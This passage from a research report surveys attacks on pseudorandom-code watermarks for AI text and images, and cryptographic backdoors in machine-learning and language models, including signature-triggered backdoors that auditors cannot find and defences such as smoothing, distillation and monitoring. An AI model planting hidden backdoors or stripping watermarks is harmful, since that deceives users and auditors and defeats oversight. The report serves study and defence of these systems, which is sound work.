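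The owner's detector did not find the watermark at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of texts, but the model had begun to mix languages. At 1.6 and above the text was nearly unreadable. The researchers ran their attacks at 1.8, so their results for text apply to a watermark that would be impractical to deploy in this form.

They generated 128 keys for each setting and 16 texts or images with each key. The attacker has to decide whether a batch made with one key is watermarked:

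| Model and attack | Weight | Keys open to the attack | Marked batches detected | Unmarked batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, meet in the middle | 3 | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, meet in the middle | 4 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, weak keys | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, weak keys | 4 | 63% | 59% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion, meet in the middle | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion, meet in the middle | 4 | 79% | 66% | 4% |
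| Stable Diffusion, weak keys | 3 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion, weak keys | 4 | 2.3% | 100% | 0% |

The 61% in the first row probably reflects the attackers' threshold. With 20% of bits wrong, a weight-3 check should hold 61% of the time, and the attackers counted a batch as watermarked only if at least 60% of the results were positive. They had recovered an average of about nine checks per key, so a marked batch would often fall below the threshold by chance. With a slightly lower threshold or more texts, they would have detected more marked batches.

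The attacker also has to run the generator backwards to read the signs from an image, and the owner may keep the generator secret. Wang and colleagues repeated the weight-3 tests using related models instead of the generator itself. The meet-in-the-middle attack detected 95% of batches when it used a closely related model and 61% when it used an older version of Stable Diffusion. The weak-key attack detected at least 95% with either model.

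They tested removal only on images. For each of 100 images, they searched for a faint change to the pixels that would reverse the signs of the starting noise. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 removed the watermark from 67% of images, and allowing 16 removed it from 96%. In the released code, this step uses results saved while generating the image, so the test seems to have given the attacker the flip-free codeword instead of making them recover it. This may not matter much, because the encoder flips only 1.8% of the bits in this scheme, and an attacker who used the signs in the image would have nearly the same target.

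### Testing the remedies

The first of three remedies Wang and colleagues suggest is to use longer codes and heavier checks. By their calculation, the difficulty of the meet-in-the-middle search reaches 128 bits with a code of 2^20 bits at weight 15, or 2^32 bits at weight 9. But heavier checks tolerate fewer errors. At weight 15 and 2^20 bits, the original detector tolerates at most about 8% errors, and the DeepSeek texts had 20%. To detect weight-15 checks at 20% errors, the original detector's rule would need a code of about 2^48 bits. A sharper threshold, five standard deviations above chance, would still need about 2^27 bits.

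The noise attack also limits security, because heavier checks force the owner to add less noise, which makes the flips easier to find. Only a longer code raises this limit. For a code of 2^24 bits, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives at most 122 bits of security at any check weight, 72 of which come from the n³ term. Reaching 128 bits of security therefore requires a code longer than 2^24 bits, and a still longer one if the algebra takes as little computation as suggested above.

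The longest output of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is 2^15 tokens. Even at a generous 32 bits per token, that is 2^20 bits, a sixteenth of the required 2^24. At DeepSeek's 18 bits per token, a single codeword of the required length would fill about 930,000 tokens. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion has at most 2^16 numbers, 1/256 of the required length.

A new key generator remedies the weak keys by choosing the sparse checks first, each from all n positions, and then calculating a matching G. This is close to Christ and Gunn's main design, and it makes the accidental duplicates that the old generator produced much rarer.

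As printed, however, the new generator creates duplicates of another kind. For a code of 131,072 bits, it computes a matrix whose last 1,311 rows each contain a single 1, in a different column. It then keeps g columns at random and discards the rest. At weight 3, g is 48, so 1,263 of these rows lose their only 1 and become identical rows of zeros. The corresponding bits of every codeword are z plus noise, and anyone who compares a few dozen outputs would notice that these bits hardly change from one to the next. Mixing the columns at random instead of discarding them would avoid this.

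Checks of weight 3 would remain a problem even then. If two checks share two of their three positions, adding them gives a check of weight 2. When there are almost as many checks as positions, about nine such pairs should occur, whatever the key's length.

The calculation also takes about n³ steps per key, which is manageable for 16,384 bits. The other remedy calls for 2^24 bits, which would need about 2^72 steps, and storing the full matrix of checks would take 35 terabytes.

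The last remedy is specific to images. Gunn and colleagues hide a 512-bit message along with the watermark, and their decoder for it requires a low, constant weight. Wang and colleagues recommend dropping this decoder, so that the weight can be higher, and adding more noise. At the 7.4% error rate in their tests, the original detector allows weights of up to 10. The meet-in-the-middle formula gives about 59 bits at a weight of 10, which is better than 22 but still within reach of a well-funded attacker. That weight also tolerates almost no editing of the image, and any added noise would lower the permitted weight.

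### Codes published since

According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, every earlier code of this kind hides a pattern that involves only about log n positions. A larger pattern would not survive the errors, and a search of about n^(log n) steps can always find one this small.

Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, prove that pseudorandom codes tolerating a constant error rate cannot be built from standard tools such as hash functions or public-key encryption if the construction uses those tools only as black boxes. Any solution therefore has to rely on a more specialised assumption. The difficulty resembles the trade-off in green-list watermarks, where short contexts repeat and long ones rarely survive editing.

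Christ, Golowich and colleagues propose a watermark based on Reed–Solomon codes, which protect CDs and QR codes from damage. The secret key shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols separately at each position. The encoder then adds noise. They conjecture that the result looks random, and show that leaving out any of these three steps can make it insecure. Searching over small patterns does not apply here, and the best attack may need close to exponential time. The detector is also meant to keep working after a limited share of edits, even by someone who knows the key.

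The conjecture is new, though it follows from an older one that cryptographers use for private database queries. The code has no public key, so only the owner can add the watermark.

The cryptanalysts are sceptical of all the published codes. In *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they object that most have no concrete parameters, that one Reed–Solomon version handles only deletions, and that another takes exponential time to decode. The objection about deletions is hard to square with the main theorem of Christ, Golowich and colleagues, which covers edits in general.

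*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) addresses the problem that made the DeepSeek texts unreadable. Its scheme needs only one bit of unpredictability in a constant share of the tokens, however large the vocabulary. The scheme relies on the strong form of LPN, as the original does, and is so far only theoretical. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) converts codes that survive substitutions into codes that also survive insertions and deletions. The conversion needs no further assumptions, but any weakness in the starting code would carry over.

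Wang and colleagues (2026) also extended their attack from detecting the image watermark to reading its hidden message. They recovered 10,000 checks for each of 100 public keys at weight 3 and fed them into the owner's decoder, which read the message correctly in 97.99% of 10,000 images. This is a more serious breach than detection because the message could be a user's identity.

Their replacement drops the public key and protects the message with conventional encryption. For each image, the software draws a random 64-bit number and stores it with an ordinary error-correcting code. It then encrypts the message using that number and a 256-bit secret key. Anyone without the key would have to break the cipher to read the message.

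The replacement doesn't guarantee that outsiders can't tell marked images from unmarked ones. Classifiers trained on images made with a single key told them apart with just under 60% to about 70% accuracy, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing. A rival scheme, T2SMark, is less secret because its keys have only 16 bits, so an attacker has just 65,536 to try.

A watermark that nobody can detect may still be easy to remove. Lee and Chang (2026) explain in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that the detector in the scheme by Gunn and colleagues depends only on the signs of the starting noise, so anyone with a marked image knows what to change. An earlier defence hid what to change by applying a secret rotation to the noise. Lee and Chang recovered the rotation by sending a prepared batch of queries to the detector,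 after which the defence no longer protected any image.

Their own scheme applies a new secret transformation to each image. They prove that an attacker with the same access to the detector can do no better than one who adds plain random noise √2 times as strong.

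## Triggers protected by cryptography

A watermark has to survive editing, so the codes in the previous section hide small patterns, which are vulnerable to search. A backdoor trigger rarely has to survive editing, because the person who uses it controls the input. Its maker can therefore protect it with a digital signature, a tool that cryptographers have studied for decades.

In a signature scheme, whoever holds the secret signing key can produce a signature, a string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check that a signature fits its message, but can't produce one for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. A model whose hidden behaviour depends on such a check needs to contain only the verification key, so reading the weights doesn't tell a searcher how to set off the backdoor.

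### What the theorems say

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

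h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where 1 and −1 stand for the classifier's two possible answers.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from a classifier that honest training produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A backdoor may be undetectable only to someone with black-box access, or also to someone with white-box access. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

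Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem for a searcher who can only query the model and another for a searcher who has the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the second result to more models.

| Theorem | Models covered | What the searcher has | Do seen triggers help make new ones? | Assumption |
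|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries | No | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Weights and training data | Yes | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any classifier network that its developer obfuscates | Weights after obfuscation | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

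A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography assumes that such functions exist, so the first theorem needs only a mild assumption. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points.

The random-features theorem covers a method from 2007 in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still miss the backdoor unless it also checked where those numbers came from. The theorem does not cover modern language models, because training changes all of their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

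Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two have the same length and behaviour, nobody can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The bank then has the weights but can't learn much from them. The theorem doesn't cover a bank that refuses obfuscated models, so this assumption matters more in practice than the cryptographic ones. For language models, the result also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

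Draguns and colleagues (2024) describe a language model backdoor that they call unelicitable, meaning that even a defender who has the weights can't trigger it. This property depends on the strength of the cryptographic functions in the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists the backdoor among those that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

### Finding a trigger and noticing a backdoor

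An auditor who cannot find a trigger may still notice that the model has a backdoor. With Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even given the model's full description. But they do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads that description. An auditor who found a signature check inside a loan classifier could reject the model, or edit the weights so that the check always passes and watch what the model does.

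Draguns and colleagues likewise say that their backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone with the weights. But a searcher who only queries such a model can neither find the trigger nor notice the backdoor.

The random-features backdoor has the opposite strengths. Nobody can detect it, even with access to the weights, as long as the lattice assumption holds. But anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can activate the backdoor on any other input. If a bank kept every application and learned that one customer had bought the service, it could recover the trigger by comparing that customer's original and altered applications.

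### Why search fails

Every method in the earlier sections that beat blind guessing relied on some kind of leak. A signature check provides almost none.

A signature check rejects a signature with one wrong bit just as it rejects random noise, so a searcher can't tell when a guess is close. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers with a signature hidden in the pixels. With a valid signature in the right place, accuracy fell from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. With even one wrong pixel, accuracy was exactly the same as without a backdoor. The trigger effective radius, described earlier for image triggers, is close to zero, so following gradients doesn't help find the trigger.

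The working set is also a tiny share of all inputs, although it is large in absolute terms. Every input has a trigger close to it, because the key holder can sign any message. But if only one candidate in 2^128 passes the check, a blind search is as hopeless as trying every 128-bit watermark key. Grover's algorithm would still need around 2^64 rounds. (A large quantum computer could attack some signature schemes in a faster way, which is why Ngo and colleagues also use Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist one.)

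The leakage scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues also has little to find, because it depends on the model memorising poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor needs no training data. If a model did leak an old triggered input, the searcher could replay it to prove that a backdoor exists. But because the backdoor is non-replicable, the searcher still couldn't make a trigger for a different input. A defender also gains little by blocking each trigger that turns up, since the attacker can sign as many new ones as they like.

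### Why poisoned data can't teach a model such a check

Most of the backdoors in this report came from poisoned training examples, and Kaneko proves that those backdoors can't have this kind of protection. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The theorem covers attackers whose rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker collects a sample S of inputs labelled by V and trains a model on it. Let B(model, x) be 1 if the hidden behaviour appears on input x. Then

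h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that recognises triggers, and it came from nothing but labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good program.

If the backdoor misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the detector h disagrees with the trigger rule V on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. For instance, a backdoor that fires on 95% of triggered prompts and 2% of clean ones gives the defender a detector that is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training can't teach it to the model. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

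Kaneko checked this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule equivalent to a hard lattice problem. Backdoors from earlier work, with triggers based on grammar, style or word statistics, showed the same link between attack success and reconstruction.

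The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which a searcher lacks. Anyone could learn a trigger of five random tokens from a handful of examples, but someone with no examples still faces the 2^75 candidates calculated earlier. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply trigger examples. The result is more useful for judging which kinds of triggers an attacker could have planted. Someone who supplies the finished weights can install a signature check, but someone can't install one this way just by slipping poisoned pages into a developer's training data.

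### Signatures as ownership watermarks

Ngo and colleagues also use the signature check to benefit the model's owner. They leave the classifier unchanged and connect a verification circuit alongside it. The user gets either the classifier's answer or the circuit's, depending on whether the signature is valid. They tested three uses, all on a ResNet-18 network.

For the watermark, the owner picks 100 images of handwritten digits and derives a label for each from a hash of the image and a secret key. With the owner's signatures, the circuit overrode the classifier and the model gave the correct label for all 100 images. Without them, it gave the correct label for 14% of the images on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and for none on ImageNet. Accuracy on the normal task stayed at 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet, because the watermark doesn't change the classifier's weights.

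Authentication works the other way round, with the circuit taking over only when the signature is invalid, so users with a valid key get the classifier's answers. Users without one got 9.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about what guessing would give. In the design as described, users send their secret signing key with each query. This is an odd use of a signature scheme, whose main advantage is that the signer never has to reveal the key.

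To test leak tracking, the researchers simulated 100 customers, each with a copy of the model that gives its own set of labels for the same 100 images. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly and, on CIFAR-10, matched other customers' labels 10.04% of the time on average. The highest match with another customer's labels was 23%, which is consistent with chance, since about one of the 9,900 pairs of customers should match that well by luck.

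| Use | Dataset | With the right key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 14% |
| Watermark | ImageNet | 100% | 0% |
| Authentication | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| Authentication | ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% |
| Tracking (average) | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.04% |
| Tracking (average) | ImageNet | 100% | 0.10% |

Ngo and colleagues call the watermark provably robust, and their proofs are convincing against an attacker who can only query the model. Such an attacker can't forge a signature or tell from the answers that the verification circuit is there. Ngo and colleagues also prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, as long as the circuit stays in place. But a thief who has stolen the files can delete the circuit, which leaves an unmarked classifier with full accuracy. Deleting it also defeats the authentication and the tracking.

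Ngo and colleagues name the need for black-box access as a limitation and leave the white-box case for future work. This matters because the thief they describe takes the model with malware or inside help, and would therefore have the model's files. Adi and colleagues' 100 abstract images are easier to forge but harder to remove, since the network's ordinary weights store them. The cryptographic circuit also can't stop a thief from training a copy on the model's answers, though authentication makes those answers harder to get.

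Hiding the signature in the image itself, as their attack does, also slows the network down. Reading out a 2,420-byte Dilithium2 signature made the smallest network up to 25.8 times slower on ImageNet. That signature doesn't fit into a CIFAR-10 image, so they used a 64-byte one there.

### Defences that need no trigger

A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to stop it from working by altering the input. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the defender averages the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. They prove that, for any classifier and any noise level σ, two inputs much closer together than σ then get almost the same answer. For example, a bank could average its model's decisions over slightly different loan amounts, so that the last digits no longer matter.

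The averaged classifier is nearly as accurate as the original only if the true answers change smoothly, meaning similar applicants deserve similar decisions. The defender also needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows σ can make larger changes or use a signature that tolerates some noise. Raising σ stops more of these attacks but makes the model less accurate.

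Further training can fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but has zero gradient at its weights for any loss function. Gradient descent therefore can't change the network, however long training lasts. The defender can avoid this problem by training a new model to imitate the suspect one. If the defender uses only the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, those answers contain no trace of a signature check, so the copy doesn't learn it. Ngo and colleagues' watermark is also lost when a model is copied this way. This defence requires the compute to train a second model.

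A customer who wants only computing power could ask the trainer for a mathematical proof that training ran as agreed. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or generate them jointly with the trainer, because an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training. The proof also doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the model.

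*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The methods need only query access and use random self-reducibility, meaning that the answer to any question can be computed from the answers to random ones. For example, suppose the true answers obey a linear rule f. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts. Each query is random on its own, so even if x contains a trigger, the queries almost never do. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time for every x, and the defender can reduce errors further by repeating the process and taking the most common answer.

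The guarantee depends on the true answers, which an attacker can't change. This gets around undetectability, but only if the task has a suitable structure. There is no known way to use the answers to random questions to work out whether an essay is fair or a program is safe.

The defender can also monitor what the model does while it is in use. A signature protects only the trigger, not the behaviour that follows, so a scanner that checks every program the model writes for security holes would catch a backdoor that inserts them. Monitoring doesn't work when each bad answer looks normal on its own, as a wrongly approved loan does. It also gives no warning before the first attack, because until then the model behaves like a clean one.

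### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and key search

A searcher could also treat the check as a logic puzzle. Any hash or signature check can be written as a long list of simple conditions on bits, and a setting of the unknown bits that satisfies them all gives a working trigger. If each condition involves at most three bits, the puzzle is called 3-SAT. Cryptanalysts already use programs that solve such puzzles on shortened versions of hash functions.

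The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* notes that the proof came with a version that the proof checker Lean accepted. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and OpenAI's paper both achieve a running time of

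2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks, but extremely slowly. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. After several improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables; the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. For puzzles with only one condition per variable, the estimate is about 2^420 conditions. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm of the same general design can beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone would not make the design practical.

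OpenAI's algorithm is no closer to practical use. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) traced the constants through the algorithm's sharpest proof. For puzzles with a limited number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every setting only when the total number of variables and conditions is more than a billion binary digits long.

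Key search is an even worse fit, because most of the variables in such a puzzle aren't part of the key. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, computes two new 32-bit words in each of its 64 steps, which makes 4,096 intermediate bits. Even if these were the only variables and the hidden constant in the faster bound for such puzzles, 2^(O(n/√log n)), were 1, the algorithm would take about 2^1,420 steps. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 tries, since the key determines all the other bits. The algorithm would beat that only if the whole puzzle had fewer than about 300 variables.

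No published work appears to derive any effect at key sizes used in practice. Impagliazzo told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that the result is not a security threat, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption.

The theorems about undetectable backdoors are also unaffected. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can break the cryptography, and the new algorithms take far longer than polynomial time. The new algorithms also need far more than the roughly 2^√n steps that attackers are allowed under the strong assumption behind some of the codes in the previous section. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, has not been refuted. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed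 ε above zero.

Attacks on particular schemes are a more immediate danger to a protected trigger. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, including HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimates that the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps for the smallest version of HAWK. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to under five minutes. The estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, so recovering their keys is still far out of reach.

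Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that is being standardized. Hash functions have held up better. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) covers finding inputs that produce a chosen hash, but only for versions of SHA-256 with less than a third of its 64 steps.

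The maker of a backdoor can't replace its signature scheme in copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. If someone later finds an attack on the scheme, an auditor could use it to find triggers in all of those copies.
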